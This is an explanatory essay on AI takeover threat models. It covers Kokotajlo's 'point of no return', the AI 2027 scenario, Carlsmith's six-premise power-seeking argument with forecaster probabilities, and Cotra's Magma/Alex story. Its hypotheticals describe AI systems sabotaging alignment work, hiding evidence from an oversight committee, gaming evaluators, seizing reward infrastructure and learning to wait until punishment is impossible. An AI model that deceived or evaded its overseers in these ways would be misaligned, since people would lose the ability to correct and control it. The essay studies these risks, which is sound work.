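Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by what the world is like before the first major potential point of no return. By his definition, a takeoff is slower if smaller failures come first and people can learn from them, if the important AI systems are diverse rather than copies of one model, if many people are alarmed, and if progress is spread across many projects. He adds that the world should already be strange by then, with many important things happening fast.

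To show that this can differ from Christiano's measure, he describes two possible takeoffs. In one, new technology takes years to spread. Weaker AI has become very profitable, there have been many warning shots, and everyone is worried. Then somebody builds an AGI that only pretends to be aligned, and it quickly neutralises its opposition. By the time the older inventions have spread widely enough to affect growth, far more advanced technology exists, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's measure, though people had plenty of warning.

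In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres, and its partner company uses them to build a human-level AGI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it hardly affects the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition. The point of no return soon passes. Restrictions on the AGI and shortages of computing power then slow growth, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's measure, even though people had very little time to learn.

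This matters for Garfinkel's hope that gradual progress would give people enough warning, which depends on failures that people can learn from while they can still act on the lesson. Smooth growth in output doesn't guarantee such failures. Kokotajlo's definition comes closer to the right question, but it is much harder to apply. He gives no thresholds for his conditions, and nobody can check them without some idea of when the point of no return will be. He accepts the loss of precision and hopes for better indicators. For example, he prefers the stock-market value of the leading AI companies to world output.

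### The last decision in AI 2027

Kokotajlo is not a typical gradualist. His list of ways the point of no return could precede growth begins with a classic fast takeoff, and in 2025 he published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of something close to one, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpasses people at every cognitive task by December. When they published it, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

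Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many sceptics expect shortages of computing power and the slow pace of automation to stretch such a transition over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first reason, arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. There can be a point of no return at either speed, because people can lose their influence within nine months or over thirty years. Two of Kokotajlo's three examples from 2020 involve no sudden leap.

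The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In September 2027, its researchers find that an AI called Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging the work. Other tests suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario's summary labels this decision "Branch point: slowdown or race?", and the story has a different ending for each choice. The table follows the race ending.

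| Date | Event in the race ending |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4; the US president turns down a Chinese offer to pause |
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is available to the public and is transforming the economy |
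| 2029 | The United States and China replace their AI systems with a joint successor, which is also misaligned |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

The killing comes more than two and a half years after the vote. For some of that time, people could probably still have shut the system down. In December 2027, Agent-5 decides against an open coup because the humans could likely "pull the plug" if they tried. But it knows what evidence would alarm the committee, and it makes sure the committee never sees any. By 2029 everyone understands that AI could overpower them, and their trust in it grows a little each week that it doesn't.

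In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two of its ten members vote differently. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and questions them separately. They contradict one another, and the company gets enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. So correction still works in October, even on a system that is already plotting against its makers.

A scenario can't show that control of the future would depend on two votes, because its authors had to put the fork somewhere. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the same team, lists the shutdown of Agent-4 as a difference from the original scenario and gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. The original scenario also gives only limited support to Kokotajlo's argument about growth. GDP is already "ballooning" in December 2027, so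 growth speeds up at about the same time as people lose control, not years afterwards.

The slowdown ending may have its own point of no return. It finishes with a superintelligence aligned to the committee, whose members then hold power over everyone else's future and happen to use it fairly well. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox describe this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power. They contrast it with the team's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and try to keep the process reversible.

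### Could anyone know the date?

*AI 2027* identifies December 2027 as the last chance only "in retrospect". At the time, people are very optimistic during the holiday season, with friendlier politics and wonderful new apps. This is a problem for the point of no return, which is meant to help with planning. Missing information is only part of the problem, because whether people still have influence depends on what *would* happen if they tried to change course. If they don't try, nobody sees the result, and if they try and fail, they may have been too late or may have gone about it badly.

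The date also depends on whose influence is meant. In the race ending, the worried researchers at OpenBrain lose theirs in October, when the vote goes against them, but the president could still accept the Chinese offer in November. Kokotajlo's definition refers to "we AI risk reducers", a small group that might lose its influence long before governments lose the power to act. The no-retries premise requires the later date, because under that premise *nobody* will be able to correct the failure.

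The point of no return also depends on the means available to prevent a takeover, just as a boat drifting towards a waterfall has to turn back sooner if its crew has oars rather than an engine. An international agreement that already provides for inspecting data centres, for example, would move the date later. This makes the concept less objective than it sounds, but it also means that people can influence the date.

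Kokotajlo also doesn't specify how much influence people have to lose. He writes that they will have "significantly less influence" than they used to, and acknowledges that they might lose it gradually over several years, or might have started losing it years ago. Suppose that the best possible effort today could cut the chance of catastrophe by 40 percentage points, and that this figure shrinks by a fifth every year. The total loss of influence passes half in the fourth year, three-quarters in the seventh and 90% in the eleventh. Any of these could count as "significantly less", so the definition doesn't identify a particular time.

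Now suppose the figure stays near 40 until a committee votes, and then drops to 3. All three thresholds fall on the same day, so it hardly matters which one you choose. "Point of no return" therefore describes events like the vote in *AI 2027* well. It is a poor description of slow losses like those in Christiano's whimper story, where it is clearer to say that action gets less effective each year. People should still act early in that case, but there is no single occasion that they have to get right.

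Influence can also grow. In *AI 2027*, an employee leaks the evidence against Agent-4 to the press, and the public reaction helps push the government into setting up the committee. Officials have more control over OpenBrain in October than they had in September. Researchers also learn more about AI over time, and politicians may become more willing to listen. A loss of influence is a point of no return only if it is permanent, but Kokotajlo's definition doesn't distinguish permanent losses from temporary ones.

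People can still watch for some of the conditions that would make a loss permanent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, and the older AI systems that monitor Agent-4 are much less intelligent than it is. The committee could have discovered both facts before it voted, without knowing whether Agent-4 was misaligned, although it could not have used them to work out how many months it had left.

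## Carlsmith: the correction premise in the six-step argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates how likely people are to fail to correct AI systems that have openly started seeking power. The fifth of his argument's six premises is that people don't bring the problem under control. Christiano and Kokotajlo describe ways people could lose the ability to correct AI, but neither gives such an estimate.

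The argument is about systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS. An APS system has *advanced* capabilities, meaning that it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes *plans* using a model of the world and carries them out. It is also *strategically* aware, so its model is reasonably accurate about what it would gain from having power over people. According to the argument, by 2070:

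1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
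5. Some of this misaligned power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should live long enough to see whether the claims come true. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for worrying about power-seeking AI, calls Carlsmith's argument a leading formulation of that case in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

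Premise 5 contains the no-retries claim, because the disempowerment is permanent and people can't try again. But the words "in aggregate" mean that no single AI system has to be responsible. If a thousand systems each gained a little power that nobody took back, and together they ended up with nearly all of it, Premise 5 would be true even though nobody ever ran a system that could have overpowered humanity by itself.

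Correction also affects premise 4. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, so damage on that scale would mean people had responded badly to those warnings. Under premise 5, people also keep failing to correct the problem afterwards.

### Easy and hard corrections

Carlsmith's easy case of correction is shutting down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet. For a hard case, he imagines a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. Deleting 9,999 of 10,000 copies might achieve very little, because the last one could spread again, and the people deleting them wouldn't know that there were 10,000.

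Carlsmith thinks people may well correct enough failures to avert catastrophe. His argument doesn't assume any of the five kinds of dramatic takeoff, but he thinks speed matters. If AI improves very quickly, people get less experience with failures and less time to act on it, and much else in society is in upheaval at the same time. Slower progress helps with all of this, but it doesn't by itself produce an alignment method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable and that developers can afford to use. Without one, the failures might still get worse, just over a longer period.

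### Why warning shots may not be enough

Carlsmith agrees with much of Garfinkel's argument that gradual progress should give people plenty of warning. Weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them. Researchers may also try to provoke such behaviour in environments they are confident they can control. If early systems lie to people, break out of these environments or get hold of resources without permission, Carlsmith thinks everyone should be very worried about the methods used to align them. He would prefer such warnings to come early, when the misbehaviour is easier to contain and there is more time for research.

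Warning shots can come only so early. The most worrying behaviour is acting aligned during testing while planning to seek power later, and a system can't do that until it understands the difference between testing and deployment. Carlsmith doesn't count false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a warning shot of this kind.

He thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic, partly because recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Some apparent solutions only change what people can see. For example, if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn not to tell lies that they would detect. Suppose it tells 100 different lies in testing and the testers catch 80. Training gets rid of those 80, and the testers find nothing wrong in the next round. The other 20 remain, and the testers now have less reason to look for them.

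Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not alignment has improved. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people will notice. Its developers may then conclude that the earlier misbehaviour came from a lack of intelligence, which they have now fixed. He adds that seeing why power is useful and seeing how to avoid getting caught may be closely related skills. If so, the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if capabilities improve gradually.

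This is the most direct answer to Garfinkel, because it separates gradual progress in AI from gradual evidence about it. But it works only if the two skills develop at nearly the same time, and they might not. A system could seek more computing power long before it can judge what a security team will notice. Carlsmith thinks people will probably see crude deception first, like the lies children tell and adults easily spot. A world with no warnings at all therefore seems less likely than one in which warnings come and then stop.

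Finally, some people may understand the warnings and carry on anyway. To explain why, Carlsmith imagines highly intelligent chimpanzees who can design vaccines, cure cancer and win elections, and will do so for the right rewards. They don't care about helping humans and would seize power if it got them more food and entertainment. Even people who knew this would find it hard not to use them during a pandemic, and a politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it.

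He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began high-level discussions in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began forming in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it. An anonymous reviewer of his report added that far fewer people will be able to build APS systems than can emit greenhouse gases. That difference seems important because a government can inspect a few large developers much more easily than it can change how everyone heats their home.

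Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects much less from warnings. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicts that the world still won't ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Only a handful of academics support that research, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but he points to the strong reactions against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters than the pandemic.

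Carlsmith also asks what would happen if an AI crashed the financial system and attacked everyone with a biological weapon, killing 50 million people before an extreme effort brought it under control. He can readily imagine research bans afterwards, and even countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares accepts that such a disaster might change people's minds, but doesn't expect one to happen, because an AI that could kill 50 million people could probably kill everyone.

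The pandemic and nuclear examples support opposite conclusions, and one difference between them may be how much people lose by stopping. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal instead, but a company or army that gives up its most capable AI may have no comparable substitute. This supports Soares's view for economically valuable AI, though people might still ban one especially frightening kind of system.

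### Competing with many systems

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on one AI ruling the world. No single person or institution rules it now, yet chimpanzees have no control over what people do to their forests. Humans could end up in a similar position among many competing AI systems. Carlsmith would call the human position tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and were also responsible for most scientific, technological and economic growth.

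Having many systems can also help people. Whether a system succeeds in gaining power depends partly on its opposition. Carlsmith expects future defenders to be much better at detecting and containing dangerous AI than anyone was in 2021, partly because they will have AI of their own. Misaligned systems may get in one another's way, and a system better than any individual human worker might still lose to a well-equipped organisation.

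He goes through the things a power-seeking system might need, and most of them come with obstacles:

- **Computing power.** More of it would let a system run more copies of itself, but a factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars.
- **Hacking.** What counts is how a system's attacks do against the defences of its own time, which will have improved.
- **New technology.** Developing a weapon may take laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, which are hard to hide.
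- **Human help.** A system could pay people, persuade them or blackmail them. It will need them less if factories and weapons are already automated.

An AI could also gain power by selling services that people want. This makes correction harder, and better defences don't solve the problem. If a company's AI steals $10 million, the company's bank will try to stop it. But nobody has an obvious reason to object if the AI earns the company $10 million and gradually takes over its purchasing, hiring and investment decisions, even though it may gain much more power this way than by stealing.

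### How corrections build on one another, and how they fail

Correcting one failure can make it easier to correct others. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislators might pass new laws, and countries might sign agreements. Carlsmith thinks humans could get even quite severe failures under control, including AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating large numbers of people. A frightening enough failure might even lead to a worldwide ban that would have seemed impossible before.

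Carlsmith finds some encouragement in history. Accidents contributed to the decline of nuclear power in the United States, though he thinks that decline may have done more harm than good. He also believes that in 1950 he would have predicted many more nuclear weapons by 2021 than there were. People have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons, not because it was too difficult.

This process could fail if aligned systems cost more to run, say 30% more, than riskier systems with the same abilities. Researchers call such extra costs an *alignment tax*. Unless everyone agrees to pay it, careful companies will have trouble competing. People trying to correct misaligned AI would face the same tax, since they will presumably want to use aligned AI to do so. They would have to catch the riskier systems with tools that are more expensive or less capable.

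Caution also varies widely between developers. If nine companies withdraw a product after an accident and the tenth keeps selling it, the tenth gets their customers. The others then have to decide whether to bring theirs back. Carlsmith thinks there might come a point when nearly all careful actors know that certain systems are dangerous, but people still use them.

A system may also behave well for years after deployment, like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's bang story, until failures by other AI systems have disrupted society enough to make an open attempt to gain power worthwhile. Until then, people would have nothing to correct and no accident to learn from.

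This last problem is the most serious for anyone who hopes to learn from failures as they happen. An international agreement could reduce the other two by imposing the tax on everyone and holding careless developers to the same rules. But an agreement on how to respond to misbehaviour would do little about a system that hadn't misbehaved yet. People would need a way to find out what it was trying to do, which is part of the unsolved technical problem.

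### Letting AI keep what it has taken

Carlsmith mostly assumes that people won't let an AI keep power that it gained through misaligned behaviour. However, taking that power back might do too much damage. A system might have made so many backup copies that removing them all would require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Or it might control weapons powerful enough to make a long conflict extremely destructive. People might then accept a compromise, perhaps one that restricts the system to one part of the economy.

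Such a compromise may not last, because a system that has long-term goals and has already gained power against people's wishes will have reason to seek more. Carlsmith thinks the situation would probably be quite dire by this stage.

Suppose an AI has spread through the world's payment networks and takes 0.1% of every transaction. Removing it would mean shutting the networks down for a month, so governments decide to tolerate it. Two years later it takes 1%, and a second system has done something similar to shipping. Shutting down both for a month would be even more disruptive, so governments again decide to wait. Each decision could be reasonable given the choices available at the time. If AI eventually controls nearly everything, it will be hard to identify which decision led to that outcome.

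### No single button to press

For the same reason, Carlsmith's argument has no obvious critical try. In his replies to Soares, he questions whether operating "in the real world" is a single, irreversible step. Developers usually release a system to a limited group, see what goes wrong, and take back some of its responsibilities if they have to. Any of these steps could be fatal, but how likely that is depends on what people have learned by then. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine people pressing a "big red deploy button" with almost no idea of what will happen.

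Soares disagrees about how much time people will spend taking such steps. He thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which AI can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't kill everyone. In his view, small improvements in the quality of a system's thinking can suddenly change what it can do. For example, a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds may be enough for a project where a million hours by six-year-olds would be useless. If AI improves at a comparable rate, he writes, it might go "straight past the relevant threshold in a weekend".

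Carlsmith replies that technologies usually pass through a stage of working badly. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. Soares answers that someone who gets 90% of the way to designing a world-changing nanomachine may be able to do many impressive things, but can't achieve 90% of its effect on the world.

Both patterns are possible, and much depends on which one applies to taking power. If AI spends ten years in the range where its failures are serious but correctable, people will have many chances to correct them, and premise 5 becomes a question of how well they use those chances. If AI passes through that range in a weekend, the first dangerous system may be the only one that matters, and premise 5 becomes much the same as the single-moment version.

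### From six premises to 5%

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, on the assumption that the previous ones are true. The last column of the table multiplies them together.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
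| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains his 40% for premise 5 by comparing the two levels of damage. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity. But if AI has done that much damage despite all the warnings and incentives to prevent it, the world is probably in serious trouble, though he thinks it might still bring the problem under control.

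These numbers imply that correction succeeds more often than it fails, even very late. Carlsmith gives a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI will do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. That includes a 5.4% chance that it also disempowers humanity by then and an 8.1% chance that it doesn't. So his argument allows that people could have several chances to recover from enormous failures.

Halving the probability of premise 5 to 20% lowers the total to 2.6%, and doubling it to 80% raises the total to 10.3%. Even certainty that premise 5 is true would raise the total only to 12.8%, because Carlsmith thinks the earlier premises have a good chance of being false.

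Carlsmith warns against taking these estimates too precisely. His lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise give totals of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't quite fit the six premises. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about the report, objected that 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070 seemed far too high. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to over 10%, without saying how much his probability for each premise had changed.

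### What the reviewers thought of premise 5

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review a draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the forecasts of those who agreed. They include Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Soares, Thorstad, two anonymous reviewers, and Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected forecasts from *superforecasters*, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract for that work.

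The table shows the probabilities they gave for premises 4 and 5. People can fail to correct AI both before and after the trillion dollars of damage, so the last column is the product of the two probabilities.

| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
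| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Nate Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 80% | far below 1% | below 1% |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |

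Eight of the twelve individual reviewers gave premise 5 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, but these figures are misleading on their own. The anonymous software engineer gave premise 5 90%, one of the highest figures, but still thought correction would probably work, because warning shots and feedback would prevent trillion-dollar failures. If prevention had already failed, this reviewer didn't expect people to recover. Wallace gave 71% for the two premises together but only 2% for the whole argument, mainly because he put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 10%.

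Aschenbrenner thought correction relatively easy. He expected many competing actors, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from AI itself, and he expected trouble mainly if AI improved very suddenly or if many systems deceived people in the same way for a long time. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about correction depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways the world could fail to get suitable ones. The two disagree about whether the world will see misaligned AI clearly enough to use these advantages against it.

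The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. For example, they gave 58% to the claim that aligned systems will be much harder to build. Multiplying their figures gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, which isn't far from Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagree much more about whether people would then recover, which the superforecasters gave a 95% chance and Carlsmith gave 60%.

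Twenty-one superforecasters first made forecasts individually, and their answers for premise 5 ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. They then discussed the questions as a group, and other superforecasters joined in. By May 2023, the median had fallen to 5%. Their estimate for the whole argument was 1%.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, writes that the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but not by much. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he is unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already accounted for the many thoughtful people who are less worried than he is. These are fair reasons not to adopt the 5%, though a median that falls after discussion deserves some weight. Carlsmith admits that his friends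 and colleagues are heavily selected for being concerned about AI.

Rohin Shah also assigned his own probabilities to the argument's steps, for the Alignment Newsletter, before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then thought it should be closer to 4%. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies.

### Does multiplying so many premises make the answer too low?

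Soares thinks Carlsmith's total is low partly because of how he calculated it. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. With six premises the total will be about 1.5%, and with three it will be 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. People also tend to forget that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. If the first few have come true, a common cause may make the rest much more likely. Researchers call this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

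Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. In an appendix to his report, he reduces the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also restates the premises as reasons for thinking humanity will be fine, but Soares replies that this version still treats any one of those reasons as enough for survival. Soares would rather ask what has to go right. For instance, if survival required 20 years to prepare (50% likely), an easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), humanity's chance would be only 22.5%.

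Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. He thinks some claims do have several parts, and that a good argument should show how many. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you *should* multiply the probabilities. He wrote in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

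The reviewers' estimates show some evidence of the bias. Soares's figures come to 77% with three premises but 69% with six. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' figures multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Some of these gaps have other explanations, since the direct estimates may include catastrophes outside the six premises, and the product of a group's median probabilities needn't equal its median direct estimate.

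The connection between premises 4 and 5 shows how the bias could work. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at dealing with AI. In the competent world, there is a 40% chance of trillion-dollar damage and, if it occurs, a 15% chance that people fail to recover. In the incompetent world, the figures are 90% and 65%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures. But if the damage has already happened, the world is probably the incompetent one, so the correct figure for premise 5 is about 50%. Using 50% raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

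So a forecaster who overlooked this connection would estimate somewhat too low a probability. Carlsmith seems to accept that he may have done so, since he told Soares he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to allow for a stronger connection between trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment. Connections among all six premises could raise the estimate further, but they would have to be very strong to raise it from 5% to 77%. Most of that gap seems to come from disagreements about AI and how competently people will respond to it.

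Lifland raises a related objection about the argument's goal rather than its arithmetic. He thinks the argument focuses too much on avoiding catastrophe, when people need to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Correcting one system doesn't achieve that if others can build a similar one. A world that had corrected every failure up to 2070 might still have to correct the next one in 2071, and Carlsmith notes that choosing a later date would raise his estimate.

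## Cotra: takeover after AI research agents are deployed in large numbers

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes a hypothetical company that trains AI with one particular method, corrects every failure it finds, and still loses control. Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, don't specify how developers will train the systems that end up seeking power. Cotra wrote the essay at Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky was her manager. By *transformative AI* she means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in science and technology.

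She calls the method *human feedback on diverse tasks*, or HFDT. A company trains one large neural network on many kinds of task, such as writing software, forecasting and playing games. The company uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward comes from human ratings and other measures, such as whether a program runs. Cotra chose HFDT because companies already used its component techniques in 2022, so it would need far more scale but no fundamentally new idea.

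She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

1. *Racing forward*: AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
2. *HFDT scales far*: larger models trained this way on harder tasks will eventually do frontier research on their own.
3. *Naive safety effort*: companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

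Cotra finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two, without claiming that they are true, to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover. Her "more likely than not" is therefore not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which allows for the chance that people respond well to warnings.

### Magma and Alex

The company in the story, Magma, wants a model that can do anything a scientist can do at a computer. Its model, Alex, sees images of a screen and produces keystrokes. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then learns to imitate people using computers, and finally is trained with reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks. When it gives business advice, for example, its reward depends partly on how promising the advice sounds to human evaluators and partly on what happens when people follow it.

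Magma takes everyday safety seriously. If its researchers catch Alex being deceptive, they add similar situations to the training, penalise deception there, and test Alex on others they held back. They repeat this until no test they can devise shows Alex behaving deceitfully, illegally or harmfully. Cotra expects this to deal with most of the problems AI companies worry about, such as prejudiced speech or a model deleting somebody's code.

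By this stage Alex has what Cotra calls *situational awareness*. It knows that it is a machine learning model, how its training works, and what the people rating it tend to like. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. Magma trains Alex to do machine learning research and probably tells it outright what it is, so Alex can learn all this without a flash of insight.

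### Why ratings reward looking safe

Evaluators make mistakes, and Alex can predict some of them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Alex would get more reward for giving the Church's account of the solar system than for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Magma's evaluators probably have blind spots too.

For example, Alex might cut Magma's supply chain costs by holding fewer spare parts, which also makes a rare but very expensive shortage more likely. The evaluators see the lower costs every month but will probably never see a shortage. If they dislike hearing about remote risks, Alex will earn more reward by not mentioning the risk of a shortage.

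An example with made-up numbers (not Cotra's) shows why rare mistakes are enough. Suppose the evaluators reward the honest answer in 980 tasks out of 1,000 and a dishonest one in the other 20. A model that is always honest scores 980 points, and a model that gives the evaluators whatever they will reward scores 1,000. If Magma hires better evaluators and cuts the mistakes to five, the honest model scores 995, which is still lower. Even with no mistakes the two would tie, so training on these scores would not favor honesty.

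Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy *playing the training game*. She accepts that it does little harm in the laboratory, since students and employees constantly flatter the people who judge them. But she is worried because Magma now has a model whose good behaviour depends on what people can detect, and whose test results look the same as an honest model's.

In the appendices to her essay, Cotra considers several fixes and concludes that most would change how Alex games its training without stopping it from doing so. For example, Magma could have Alex answer questions from eight-year-olds while eleven-year-olds mark its honesty, then have older children mark how it treats the eleven-year-olds, and so on. Alex would learn to be honest with everyone except the best-informed evaluators Magma has, because nobody is marking how it treats them.

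Magma could also stage a fake chance to hack the website where evaluators enter their ratings, and punish Alex for taking it. Cotra thinks this would help, since Alex would pass up some real chances for fear that they were traps. But as Alex learns more science, it may find a security flaw that nobody at Magma could have planted, because spotting it takes knowledge of computer hardware that no human has.

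### From the laboratory to the world

Magma then deploys Alex, perhaps as hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, depending on how much computing power the training used. Training continues, but under very different conditions.

| | In the laboratory | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What Alex can affect | Magma's own servers | The outside world, through the internet |
| What people judge | Individual answers and actions | Broad results, such as profits |
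| Ways to gain reward against Magma's wishes | Flattery, white lies, hiding small faults | Faking records, coercing evaluators, seizing the computers that store rewards |
| If something goes wrong | Magma can easily shut Alex down or go back to an older version | Magma's control weakens as the copies change the world |

The copies do research that leads to more and better copies. They design more efficient chips, earn money that Magma spends on hardware, and improve the software they run on. Cotra expects them to fit decades of innovation into months. She compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers can no longer judge decisions such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they instead ask whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

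This resembles Christiano's whimper story, where people also end up judging AI by crude measures that it can influence. (Cotra says Christiano has influenced her views on alignment more than anyone else has.) But in her story, one company's research programme can cause the loss of understanding within months, before AI has spread through the rest of society.

### When seizing control pays better

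As long as people decide Alex's rewards, it can't always get the maximum, because they have to leave room for improvement for training to keep working, and they sometimes give a low rating by mistake. If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could keep them at the maximum. It has no realistic way of taking control in the laboratory, but the copies' chance of success rises as they get more capable and people understand less. Eventually an attempted takeover has a higher expected reward than continuing to please people.

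How Alex would attempt a takeover depends on what training taught it to care about. If it cares about a number stored in a data centre, it could seize the data centre. If it cares about people entering that number, it could take those people hostage. If it cares about people believing it has done well, it could show them impressive but fabricated records.

Alex's aims needn't change for this to happen. Once deployed, it still looks for the plan with the highest reward, as it learned to do in the laboratory. Cotra therefore treats the takeover as a case of training generalising *well*. Larger models usually cope better with unfamiliar situations, which makes many safety problems easier, but she expects it to make this one worse.

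The point of no return comes at roughly the time when a takeover becomes the better strategy. The match is inexact because the copies act on their own estimate of their chances. If they are too cautious, people may have lost the ability to stop them months before they act, without noticing, much as in Kokotajlo's account. Overconfident copies may try while people can still win.

The turning point also depends on what all the copies can do together and what they have already built. A thousand copies of Alex might be unable to take over, while a million copies of the same model with a year's head start in technology might succeed. Magma could measure exactly what a single copy can do and still not learn when the turning point will come.

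### How punishment might teach patience

If the copies try too early and Magma catches them bypassing its security, the obvious response is to give that behaviour a large negative reward, search the records for anything similar, and train Alex on more staged temptations. Cotra expects detectable bad behaviour to then fall dramatically. But the penalty could teach Alex either never to seize control or never to try when people could still punish it afterwards.

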